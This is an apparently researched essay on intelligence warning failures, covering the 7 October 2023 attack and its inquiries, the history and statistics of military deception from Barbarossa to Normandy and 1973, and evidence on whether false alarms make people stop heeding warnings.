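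Halevi's office received alerts from the Shin Bet and Southern Command at about 1:30 a.m., and his staff woke and briefed him at 3:30. He asked Aman to re-examine its information without assuming that Hamas did not want war. Hanauer and Connell know of no earlier such request from anyone so senior. Halevi and the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, then decided not to raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. The attack began at about 6:30 a.m., and 157 of those soldiers died in it.

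The officers were right to ask whether Hamas had activated SIM cards before without attacking, since that would lower the likelihood ratio, but they also needed to know how often it had happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large attack on any given night was 1 in 2,000, and that Hamas would activate the cards 90 percent of the time before one. If it also activated them on one quiet night in 200, or about twice a year, an activation would raise the chance of an attack to about 8 percent. If it did so every fortnight, the chance would be about 0.6 percent. An officer could call the activation routine in both cases, even though an attack would be more than ten times as likely in the first.

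The precedents may also have been more dangerous than they looked. Israeli intelligence learned during the war that Hamas had come close to launching Jericho Wall at least twice, around Passover and Independence Day in 2022 and 2023. If some of the earlier signs came from attacks that Hamas prepared and then put off, officers were wrong to count them as exercises. Although officers could not have known this on the night, they could have known that nobody had established what Hamas was doing on the earlier occasions.

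The worst Israeli mistake before the 7 October attack was to treat predicting an invasion and doing nothing as the only choices. Under the alarm rule, an 8 percent chance of an attack justifies an alert if missing the attack would be more than about eleven times as bad as a false alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said one hour's notice would have been enough to get his soldiers out and equipped and to close the roads.

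The generals worried about exposing their sources. Hamas watched Israeli movements, so a sudden alert could have revealed that Israel had noticed the phones. Commanders therefore kept the signs from the troops. The army's investigators concluded that the division could have increased its readiness without exposing any source. Even the officers asked to prepare two surveillance drones received only some of the information. The head of Aman, Aharon Haliva, knew of the signs but did not take part in the night's consultations, and nobody briefed the commander of the air force.

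### What the inquiries found

The army published its main inquiries in February 2025. The inquiry into that night found no negligence, but described a rigid mindset and the lack of any structured intelligence assessment. Intelligence centres had come to pass messages over encrypted systems without analysing them, and the division of work between collectors and analysts was unclear. The investigators thought the army would probably have issued an alert if a single authority had seen everything. This is plausible but untested. The generals who conferred that night knew about the SIM cards, and a single authority that saw all five signs but held the same view of Hamas might also have explained them away.

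The Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry the following month and accepted that it could have prevented the attack by acting differently. It had received both versions of the plan, in 2018 and 2022, but never treated the plan as a threat to prepare for. It also found that responsibility for warning of a war from Gaza was not clearly divided between it and the army. The summary went further than the army's inquiries in criticising government policy, which had allowed Hamas to build up its forces in exchange for quiet and had let money from Qatar into Gaza.

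In November 2025 a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reported on the quality of 25 of the army's investigations, some of which it considered unsatisfactory. According to Israel National News, it named six main causes of the failure:

1. a gap between the army's perception of Hamas and the real threat
2. an intelligence failure, both in understanding the threat and in warning of it
3. the lack of engagement with Jericho Wall
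4. a flawed organisational and operational culture
5. a persistent gap between the threats the army defined and the forces it prepared to meet them
6. poor decisions and deployment on the night

The panel said the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Its causes are hard to weigh against each other because the first, the belief that Hamas was deterred, could have produced most of the rest. An army that believed this would not engage with the Jericho Wall attack plan or deploy against it on a holiday weekend.

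Hanauer and Connell reduced the causes to two failures of leadership. Civilian leaders prioritised other threats and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza, and defence and intelligence leaders would not question what they believed about Hamas. Their study appeared in September 2024, before any of these inquiries had reported, and relied heavily on press accounts, many of them from people defending their own conduct. The official findings have since supported most of what they wrote about the army.

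Turgeman's panel thought nobody had yet investigated Jericho Wall properly, so the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave the job to another retired general, Roni Numa. Numa was still working on it in July 2026, when Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quoted him: "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." In September the army confirmed that it had released Amidror from service. Halevi spoke publicly about the attack for the first time on 1 November and called it a failure that Israel could have prevented.

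### Theory, tradecraft, technology or politics

Almost everyone accepts that Israel misunderstood Hamas. Israeli leaders thought that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and would not want to, because it preferred governing Gaza and the money that came with quiet. Hamas encouraged them to think so. These beliefs explain why an observer, a sergeant and the devil's advocate all got the same answer from different people. Each belief also helped officers dismiss evidence against the other. They could call the drills a show because they thought Hamas did not want war, and the attack plan a fantasy because they thought Hamas was too weak to carry it out.

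Hanauer and Connell put some of the blame on poor tradecraft. Aman made little use of structured techniques for testing assumptions, and its staff expressed their concerns in so many different ways that a superior could easily dismiss each as alarmist. Standard terms for probability might have helped. But experiments give little reason to expect much from structured techniques, and the red teams give further reason for doubt, since officers told to challenge the theory ended up agreeing with it. The stronger criticism is that nobody used Jericho Wall to draw up a list of things to watch for. An analyst could have done so while still believing that Hamas was deterred, and could then have compared V.'s report on the drills with the list.

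Trust in technology helps to explain why Israel knew too little about Hamas's intentions and why the attackers got so far. Milshtein, who once headed Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, thinks the service relied on technology at the expense of understanding Hamas's culture. Numa was shocked to find units where people believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. Israel had closed its unit for monitoring Arabic social media in 2021, and had spent $1.5 billion on a border wall whose sensors Hamas disabled at once. But trust in technology explains less than its critics suggest. It does not explain why the warnings were disbelieved, because some of the best came from technical collection. The observers were watching through cameras, and V. worked from intercepts.

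It is much harder to judge how far politics was responsible. By Hanauer and Connell's count, the army had 35 battalions in the West Bank on 7 October and three at the Gaza border, partly because West Bank settlers were an important constituency for Netanyahu's coalition. His government had also supported the transfers from Qatar, which helped Hamas to govern and kept the Palestinians divided. If ministers wanted to hear that Hamas was deterred, intelligence officers may have learned to tell them so. But the intelligence could just as well have shaped the ministers' views. In December 2021 the head of Aman told planners that Hamas had "a growing commitment to governing", and ministers who believed him had good reason to send the troops elsewhere. In The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, Halevi says the army, the Shin Bet and the politicians all held the same view, and that Hamas came third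 after Iran and Hezbollah because nobody knew it intended an operation on this scale.

The evidence is good enough to reject a general shortage of intelligence as the main cause, and to show that the warnings did not fail solely because they came from low-ranking people. It also shows that the army could have taken simple precautions that night even if its theory was right. It cannot separate the effect of the theory from that of the politics, because policymakers and the people who assessed Hamas agreed with each other for years. Investigators would need cabinet minutes and the estimates that ministers received to see who said what first. The army's panels had no authority to examine the politicians.

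Netanyahu has published his own 55-page account. Bergman and Robovitz (2026), in *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, dispute it on many points, including whether Jericho Wall reached him. Netanyahu long opposed a state commission with broad powers of investigation and, according to Yonatan (2026), in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, demanded a commission split between coalition and opposition representatives. On 25 November 2026 a newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill for a state commission (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). The bill has to pass three more readings, and the commission would then have a year to publish an interim report.

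## Deception and concealment as deliberate noise

Most of the misleading evidence before Pearl Harbor was accidental, but an enemy can also create noise deliberately. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of deception and surprise in war, thought that Wohlstetter's account of signals and noise left analysts vulnerable to such deception because they would attribute a planted contradiction to the usual confusion of intelligence work.

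Intelligence officers call hiding true signals denial and planting false ones deception. An army practises denial when it moves at night and keeps its radios silent, and deception when it sets up dummy tanks. The two usually go together, since a false story rarely lasts long when the truth is visible. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) treat secrecy as the core of deception rather than as something separate. They count a deception as successful only if the victim believes the false story and acts on it, and the deceiver gains from what the victim does. They complain that historians often call a deception successful when it has met only the first condition.

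### What a deceiver does to the likelihood ratio

If a neighbour can see reservists being called up before 90 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of quiet months, the likelihood ratio of that signal is 9. A deceiver can reduce it in three ways.

If the attacker conceals the call-up so that the neighbour sees it before only 30 percent of attacks, the ratio falls to 3. Concealment has a larger effect on the months when the neighbour sees nothing. A month with no sighting should divide the odds of an attack by nine if there is no concealment, but lower them by only about a fifth if there is. A neighbour who does not know about the concealment will keep dividing by nine and feel much safer than he should.

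People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In a chapter of the volume by Daniel and colleagues, Heuer described an experiment in which experienced mechanics estimated how often different faults keep cars from starting. Some worked from a full diagram of the possible causes, and others from one with three of the main branches removed. The second group should have counted all the failures from the missing branches under "other problems", but they counted only about half.

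The deceiver can also produce the warning sign when no attack is coming. If he calls up reservists in 60 percent of quiet months, a call-up becomes only 1.5 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet month, even though he has hidden nothing.

An attacker can also give an innocent reason for his preparations. A government that announces a call-up for flood relief wants its neighbour to think that the call-up would be quite likely even if no attack were planned. This takes less effort than mobilising month after month, because the neighbour has to believe the story only once.

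Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception by their effect on the victim. One increases ambiguity by making several explanations plausible, so that the victim delays a decision or spreads his forces thinly. The other misleads him by making one wrong explanation convincing. Suppose a defender thinks a landing is equally likely on each of three beaches. Planted evidence that fits all three equally well doesn't change his estimates. If the evidence is nine times as likely to appear before a landing on one of the wrong beaches as before a landing on either of the others, he should put the chance of a landing at 82 percent for that beach and 9 percent for the right one. A US Army manual described by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) still separates deception that raises an enemy's uncertainty from deception that lowers it.

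Whaley thought the ultimate goal of deception was to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". He saw little point in piling up false alternatives. A defender who guesses blindly among three targets will be wrong two times in three. With nine targets he will be wrong eight times in nine, but the deceiver has to fake at least three times as much. Complete misdirection is rare because most commanders keep something back for the possibilities they think unlikely, so a plan meant to mislead them often only confuses them.

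### The ultimatum that never came

By June 1941 Germany had massed about three million soldiers near the Soviet border, too many to hide. Stalin believed that Hitler would make demands before he attacked, as he had with Czechoslovakia and Poland. According to Daniel and colleagues, many knowledgeable observers elsewhere expected the same. Anyone who believed this could see the troops as a means of pressure. The Germans also passed the build-up off as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain.

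The belief that an ultimatum would come first explained the troop buildup and also made every day without an ultimatum reassuring. Suppose an observer in Moscow put the chance of an attack that week at 20 percent, but was 95 percent sure that an ultimatum would precede any attack. If the week began without an ultimatum, he would lower the chance of an attack to about 1 percent. Hitler could produce this evidence by making no demands.

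In Whaley's reconstruction, the story apparently started as an international rumour, which the Germans noticed and encouraged. Dozens of accurate clues still reached the Russians, but Stalin apparently dismissed the warnings as provocations by Germany's enemies, who had good reason to want him in the war.

It is hard to say how much of this the Germans caused. Stalin already expected an ultimatum, and he was so hostile to contrary reports that he threatened to silence one of his own agents for good. He might have been just as wrong without the German deception. Daniel and colleagues accept that nobody can know how much difference the most common kind of deception makes, because it reinforces what the victim already thinks.

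### The second invasion of France

In 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would cross the Channel, and most of their generals expected the main landing near Calais, where the crossing is shortest. The Allied deception plan, Bodyguard, used both of the types of deception that Daniel and Herbig describe, increasing ambiguity and misleading the enemy towards one wrong conclusion. Invented threats to Scandinavia, the eastern Mediterranean and other parts of France increased ambiguity and helped to keep German divisions in Norway and the Balkans. Another part of the plan, Fortitude South, misled the Germans by strengthening their belief that the main landing would be near Calais.

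In 1943 the planners had tried to make the Germans expect an invasion that September, but German intelligence correctly judged that there were too few troops in Britain for one. The planners learned from this failure. The Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for 1944, and the planners invented as many again. False radio traffic, rumours, bombing and the reports of double agents all pointed to an army under General George Patton in south-east England.

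The invented divisions mattered most after the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June. Because they made the Allies appear to have enough troops for two invasions, a landing that should have been conclusive evidence did little to show whether Normandy was the main attack or a preliminary to a larger one at Calais. Powerful German forces waited near Calais for six weeks.

The British controlled Germany's entire spy network in Britain. A German analyst who checked one agent's report against another's was comparing two British compositions, which is the problem of ten reports from one source again. The British were also reading German messages and could see how well the story was doing. They had expected it to collapse soon after the landing, and kept it going when they saw that it had not. (They were no better at spotting the same trick. For several years German intelligence ran all the Allied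 agents in Holland.)

Even this deception left the Germans uncertain. They concentrated troops at Calais but also covered the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, and Daniel and Herbig place the result about three-quarters of the way from confusion to complete misdirection. Roger Hesketh, who had worked on Fortitude, was careful about claiming credit for the victory, recalling Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and thought it was raising the dust.

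Changing a victim's mind is harder than confirming what he already thinks. In 1943 the Germans rightly expected an invasion of Sicily, so the British let them find a corpse carrying false plans for a landing in Sardinia. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders. Daniel and colleagues think changing a victim's mind takes a sudden, concentrated shock of this sort, and they found far fewer successful examples of this than of deceptions that confirmed what the victim believed.

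### Egypt's exercises

Before October 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft. Egypt could therefore move its army openly, as long as it gave the Israelis an explanation that fitted this belief. It held exercises near the canal, which provided an innocent reason for the movements, and it repeatedly called up and released reservists during 1973, so the last call-up looked much like the others.

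A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of how repeated harmless call-ups lower the apparent chance of war. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at 1 in *n* + 2. After one harmless call-up, the chance that the next will lead to war is 1 in 3. After ten it is 1 in 12, and after twenty it is 1 in 22. The rule assumes that every call-up comes from the same process. It fails here because the government that ordered the harmless call-ups also chose which one would lead to war.

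German forces used the same method against British coastal radar. Early in 1942 they increased their jamming a little at a time, until the operators were used to interference that made the sets almost useless. In February two German warships, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*, sailed through the Channel undetected.

Some exercises that precede an attack are not meant to deceive. Soviet troops exercised on the borders of Czechoslovakia for most of the summer of 1968, and according to Daniel and colleagues, Moscow decided to invade only at the last minute. The exercises let it prepare without committing itself, and would have let it withdraw without embarrassment. An analyst trying to tell whether they were real or a cover would have been trying to answer a question that Soviet leaders had not yet settled.

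Egypt's plan left many other signs visible in 1973, but the Israelis could fit them into their theory. As with Stalin, the theory preceded the deception and may have been enough to cause the surprise without it.

### Hamas's restraint

Before October 2023, Israeli leaders believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern. Hamas acted in line with that belief by negotiating with Israel through Egypt and staying out of the August 2022 and May 2023 fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza.

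Whether this restraint was reassuring depends on which possibilities an analyst considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave an 80 percent chance to a deterred Hamas, 15 percent to a Hamas eager for any fight, and 5 percent to one secretly preparing a large attack. The first would sit out a round of fighting 90 percent of the time, the second 20 percent and the third 95 percent. After Hamas sat out two rounds, the chance that it was eager for any fight would fall below 1 percent, but the chance that it was preparing a large attack would rise slightly, to 6.5 percent. An analyst who lumped the last two together as "hostile" would see the danger drop from 20 percent to about 7, even though a large attack had become more likely.

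In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, a former Israeli intelligence officer attributes the surprise partly to Hamas's deception, which he compares with Egypt's in 1973. The essay does not show how much of Hamas's restraint was meant to deceive Israel. A group preparing a large attack also has practical reasons to save its fighters and rockets by staying out of other groups' fights. Hamas hid little else, since it drilled within sight of the border cameras.

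### How often deception and surprise go together

Four famous successes cannot show how well deception usually works. Whaley tried to find out by searching the histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for operations that opened a war, campaign or major battle and involved strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. He found 68, including one he added too late for his main count.

| | Surprise | No surprise |
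|---|---|---|
| Deception | 49 | 7 |
| No deception | 11 | excluded |

Surprise occurred in 49 of the 56 cases that involved deception, or 88 percent, and 49 of the 60 surprises involved deception. Secrecy was much less effective, and Whaley found some more or less specific warning in every case.

These figures do not show that deception caused the surprises. They include only operations that involved deception, surprise or both, and exclude those that involved neither. Without the excluded operations, we cannot compare how often attackers achieved surprise when they used deception and when they did not. Whaley did collect 53 operations that involved neither, but he did not choose them at random or try to find them all, so we cannot use them to make this comparison.

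Whaley's search method also favoured finding a link between deception and surprise. Partway through the work, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to uncover forgotten deceptions, but it finds more of them behind surprises than elsewhere. Deceptions that fooled nobody may leave little trace in history books. If Whaley missed 50 of those, the success rate would fall from 88 percent to 46 percent.

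He also argued from casualties. When he excluded the most extreme tenth of cases, he found that attackers who achieved surprise with deception inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered. Those who achieved surprise without deception inflicted 2, and those who used deception but achieved no surprise inflicted 1.3. We would expect this pattern if deception deepens surprise, but also if the commanders who bothered with deception were better at everything else, such as moving fast and exploiting a breakthrough.

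A random sample avoids the first of these problems. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations, whereas earlier estimates were over 80 percent. With so few battles, chance alone could move either end of that range by about 15 percentage points. The result does not show how often deception works, but it is a useful corrective for an analyst who has read mostly about Normandy and assumes that every enemy is running a deception like Operation Fortitude.

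### Saving a deception for the day it matters

Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, explained why governments do not use deception all the time, even if it is very effective. He treated the means of surprise, such as double agents, broken codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedure, as a stored resource. Using one usually risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether today's crisis is important enough or whether to wait for a bigger one and risk losing the resource in the meantime.

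Two properties govern the choice, as Axelrod explained in *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, a later talk. Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work after its owner has used it. Persistence is the chance that it will still work if he leaves it alone. Ignoring any preference for early gains, the owner should use it when

stakes today > (persistence − stealth) × value of still having it next time

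Suppose a resource works only once, so its stealth is zero, and using it is worth 5 to its owner in nine crises out of ten and 100 in the rest. If the unused resource has a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next crisis, holding it through a small crisis is worth about 47, so the owner should wait for a big one. If that chance is only 30 percent, holding it is worth about 4, so the owner should use it at once.

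A long record of honest behaviour is weak evidence that a source or routine will stay honest. A double agent whose controllers are saving him for one major lie will send true reports until then, as an honest agent would, so after twenty accurate reports the likelihood ratio between them is still close to 1. The same is true of twenty military exercises that end without an attack. Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, because the record they rely on comes from times when deceiving them was not worth the opponent's while. He also thought that better means of observation might increase the potential for deception. One possible reason is that a defender who watches a routine more closely may also trust it more.

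The model assumes that the owner can judge how today's stakes compare with future ones, which few governments can do well. It also doesn't imply that a quiet neighbour is suspicious. Most neighbours are quiet because they have no plan to attack, and the base rate reflects that, but a neighbour's quiet is little reason to put the risk below the base rate.

### What suspicion costs

Heuer thought that watching for deception, the obvious defence against it, could make matters worse. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, then receives a report that is 50 percent likely before an attack and 5 percent likely otherwise. The report raises that chance to 53 percent. But suppose the analyst also thinks there is an even chance that the enemy controls the source, and that a controlled source would send such a report half the time whatever the enemy was planning. The likelihood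 ratio then drops from 10 to 1.8, and the report raises the chance of an attack only to 17 percent.

An analyst who discounts an honest source loses most of a good warning and falls back on what he already believed. A deceiver wants this if the plan was to reinforce those beliefs. Stalin, the clearest example, was highly alert to deception and suspected it in warnings that were true. His suspicion had some basis, since Britain would have gained from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union whether or not Hitler was planning one. In Heuer's view, ignoring new evidence and keeping existing beliefs helps only when an enemy wants to confuse his victim or change the victim's mind.

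Daniel and colleagues cite a survey by Whaley of ten cases in which one side received a windfall, such as secret plans that the enemy seemed to have lost. The recipients believed all five windfalls that were plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are very few, but there is a plausible reason for the pattern. A deceiver works to make the loss of the documents believable, while an officer who loses them through carelessness does not.

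A suspicion of deception is also hard to disprove. Heuer noted that an analyst can make almost any evidence fit a theory of deception, and that such a theory is more satisfying than admitting that the other side made a mistake or that nobody knows what it is doing. He suspected that analysts see deception more often than it happens. Nobody has counted how often they are wrong, because historians write about governments that were deceived and seldom about those that only imagined it.

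Even a correct suspicion of deception may come too late to undo its effect on analysts' beliefs. In one experiment Heuer described, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenters told them at random that they were doing well or badly. Even after the experimenters explained that the scores were meaningless, participants still tended to believe they were good or bad at the task, apparently because they had already thought of reasons why they would be. Analysts may likewise keep the opinions they formed from a double agent's reports after their service discovers him.

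Heuer did not think psychology offered any special method for detecting deception, beyond his usual advice to compare several explanations. Defenders get more practical help from the difficulties that deceivers face. In the Mediterranean, the British could never control all the German agents as they did at home, and their deceptions there were less precise. Defenders therefore have good reason to look for sources the enemy cannot control.

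Whaley also suggested mapping the enemy's decoys. When analysts found dummy tanks or false camps, they removed them from the map of enemy forces and thought no more about them. He had found no case of anyone outside the intelligence services receiving a map of the fakes. But an army puts its dummies where it wants the enemy to look, so a map of them might reveal what it wants the enemy to believe. In 1944, such a map would have shown many plywood dummies opposite Calais. The Germans would first have had to discover that they were fake, and by then they had few aircraft that could get close enough to see.

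## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Egypt called up its reservists so often in 1973 that Israel got used to it. An intelligence service can have a similar effect on its own government by giving warnings that come to nothing. Analysts often hold back a warning because they believe a false alarm weakens the response to the next one.

It is reasonable to trust warnings somewhat less after a false alarm, because it is evidence about the people who raised it. Suppose a minister thinks her intelligence service is equally likely to be good, meaning that one in three of its alarms is real, or poor, meaning that one in ten is. The chance that its next alarm is real is then about 22 percent. One false alarm should lower that to 20 percent, and five in a row should lower it to 14 percent. If missing an attack would be 50 times as bad as a needless alert, she should still act on the sixth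 alarm, since any chance above about 2 percent justifies an alert. The cry-wolf effect does harm when people discount alarms so heavily that they ignore ones still worth acting on.

### Hawaii in 1940 and Israel in 1973

In June 1940, as France collapsed, General Marshall ordered the Army in Hawaii to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific. Major General Charles Herron sent his troops into the field with live ammunition and kept them on alert for weeks, but no raid came. People who argue that false alarms helped cause the surprise at Pearl Harbor usually cite this alert.

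It is weak evidence, because Herron was no longer in command. Short had replaced him in February 1941, and in July, when the United States cut off trade with Japan, Short ordered a full alert. The false alarm of 1940 had evidently not made him unwilling to respond. His own July alert might have done so, since it too ended without an attack, but he said he made his choice in November because he believed the danger was sabotage. *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, lists nine conclusions about the surprise, and none attributes it to earlier false alarms.

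The same history does describe forecasts that could have somewhat reduced Washington's credibility in Hawaii. In July 1941 the Navy thought Japan would almost certainly attack the Soviet Union, probably at the end of that month or after a Soviet collapse in Europe. In mid-October it warned that Japan might attack the United States and Britain. A few days later the Army told Short that no abrupt change in Japanese policy seemed imminent. A commander who had read all this might reasonably have trusted the next message less, though nobody has shown that Short did.

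The Israeli case is stronger. In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, the Mossad's source close to Sadat, warned that war would begin in mid-May. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, military intelligence thought this very unlikely, but the army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward. No attack came, and the alert raised the standing of Eli Zeira, the intelligence chief who had argued against it. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a profile reposted from The Times of Israel, reports that neither the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, nor the chief of staff, David Elazar, would readily challenge his analyses after that.

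On 3 October, Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev, reminded Golda Meir in a briefing that his directorate had been right in May. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down. A closer comparison with the spring would have alarmed her, because aerial photographs now showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, up from 250 six months before, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May.

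Elazar's behaviour fits the cry-wolf claim less well. He had prepared for a war in May that did not come, but on 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines although Zeira still thought war extremely unlikely, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. He did not call up the reserves that day. The spring alert may have made him more cautious about taking that expensive step, but he still responded to warnings.

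### Warnings that prevent the attack

Whether Shalev's directorate had really been right in May depends on why Egypt did not attack. Most Israelis believed that Israel's preparations deterred Sadat, which would mean the warning was correct and the response worked. In an account reposted by QOSHE, Sadat meant to attack in May but waited because the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. That would mean the warning was correct when Marwan gave it.

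*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses Egyptian memoirs and minutes of Israeli meetings to reject the idea that Egypt was about to attack in spring 1973. It argues that Israeli leaders did not regard war as imminent either, and that they called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Even on this account, the government told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, so the events of May were a poor reason for calm in October. Brookings adds that much of Egypt's artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal after its spring exercise. This would make sense if Sadat had postponed an attack, but also if he was only preparing for a later one.

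A warning that deters an attack is recorded as a false alarm, which can badly distort any count of an agency's errors. The warning system described earlier detected 80 of 100 attacks and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose the government's response to each alarm deters half of the attackers. The record will then show 40 hits, 20 misses and 535 false alarms. The system will seem to catch 67 percent of attacks when it detects 80 percent, and 93 percent of its alarms will look false when the true figure is 86 percent. If the response deterred every attacker, the record would show 20 misses and no hits, and a minister might close an agency that had prevented 80 attacks.

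A bad agency can use the same reasoning as an excuse, claiming that each of its false alarms prevented a war. To check this, investigators need evidence from the other side, such as an attack order that was cancelled after the alert became known, and they rarely get it in time for it to be useful. Until they do, an accurate count of true and false alarms needs a third category for alarms that were followed by a response but no attack.

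### Electric shocks, salt and points

Weather researchers can count false alarms without this difficulty, because a warning cannot stop a frost or a tornado. Laboratory experiments avoid it too. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the early ones for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled them. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that each false alarm made the warnings less credible. But people may still obey a warning they trust less.

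LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured how people acted after false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the experiment. The participants, 354 psychology students, each played a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students had a computer aid that recommended when to salt. In one group, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations were false alarms, and in another, 38 of 56 were. The second group followed the advice less often and earned less.

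That group discounted the advice too much. About a third of its recommendations were correct, so ignoring one cost about $1,600 on average, compared with $1,000 for salting. But if the aid simply added eleven recommendations to the original 45, only two of the eleven were correct, and following them all would have cost $11,000 to save $10,000. The students lost more than that $1,000 difference because the extra advice made them less willing to follow the rest.

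The effect was moderate. LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance, and that both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. An aid that rarely gives a false alarm has a stricter threshold for warning, so it misses more freezing nights.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested the effects of false and missed alarms on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants went through ten imaginary seasons, with 500 points at stake in each. Before every season they saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 percent or more, and said how much they would pay for protection. In the first nine seasons, some participants received accurate forecasts, which gave false alarms in 13 percent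 of seasons, while others received forecasts that exaggerated the danger, which gave false alarms in 48 percent. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast.

Among people who got a warning in that last season, those with a history of accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average and those with a history of false alarms offered 305. This cry-wolf effect is real but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A third group, who had experienced many missed alarms, unsurprisingly offered more than the accurate-forecast group when there was no warning (202 points against 170). They also offered slightly more when there was one (349 against 330), so the missed alarms had apparently made them more careful in general.

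### Tornadoes

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of American tornado warnings are false alarms, depending on the place and the year. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared the ratio with deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people and injured between 14 and 32 percent more, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anybody took shelter, so something else about those places could be responsible.

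For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have acted. By their estimates, a ratio ten points higher lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

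This result supports the cry-wolf claim less strongly than it appears to, for two reasons. First, everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of about 17 places. Second, the people interviewed seemed unaware of the false alarms that were supposedly putting them off. About 65 percent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although the true ratio was above half in most areas. If false alarms work by destroying trust, how common people thought they were should have predicted whether they acted, but it did not. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the result.

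Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. Like the households Trainor and colleagues telephoned, respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings.

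### Why the results differ

In the experiments, every participant learned at once whether the alarm had been false and then faced the same choice again. People who receive tornado warnings get less clear feedback. A family may hear that a tornado touched down two counties away and count the warning as correct, or never hear what happened. People can't respond to a false-alarm rate they haven't noticed, which may be why the effect appears more reliably in the laboratory.

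Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out another reason. Places with many false alarms also differ in income, housing and exposure to storms, and surveys can't fully separate these from the effect of the alarms. Experimenters avoid the problem by assigning people to different forecasts. A survey could also easily miss an effect as small as the one they measured, so Lim and colleagues' finding does not rule it out.

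The cause of a false alarm probably matters too. In Carnation, a small town below a large dam in Washington State, the dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in about four years. The first time, in July 2020, a message told residents that the dam had failed, and they jammed the roads out of town. The mayor told Nautilus that he still drove to the evacuation site after each alarm, but nobody else came. Residents knew that every alarm had been false and that a crew working on the warning system had set off the first one by accident. After the 2018 missile alert in Hawaii, which was also an accident and lasted 38 minutes, some people said they would never trust the agency that issued it again, while others said they would prepare better for the next alert.

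The evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect that grows when people are sure the alarms were false and acting on them takes a lot of money or effort. Ministers who receive intelligence warnings are closer to the mayor's constituents than to people in tornado country. They find out whether the attack came, and mobilising an army takes far more money and effort than going down to the basement. They may therefore be more prone to the effect than the tornado surveys suggest, but nobody has tested this in an experiment with ministers.

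### Missiles that were not there

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

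In June 1980 a faulty computer chip changed zeros to twos in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. American bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the attack was not real. Three days later the same fault caused another false alarm.

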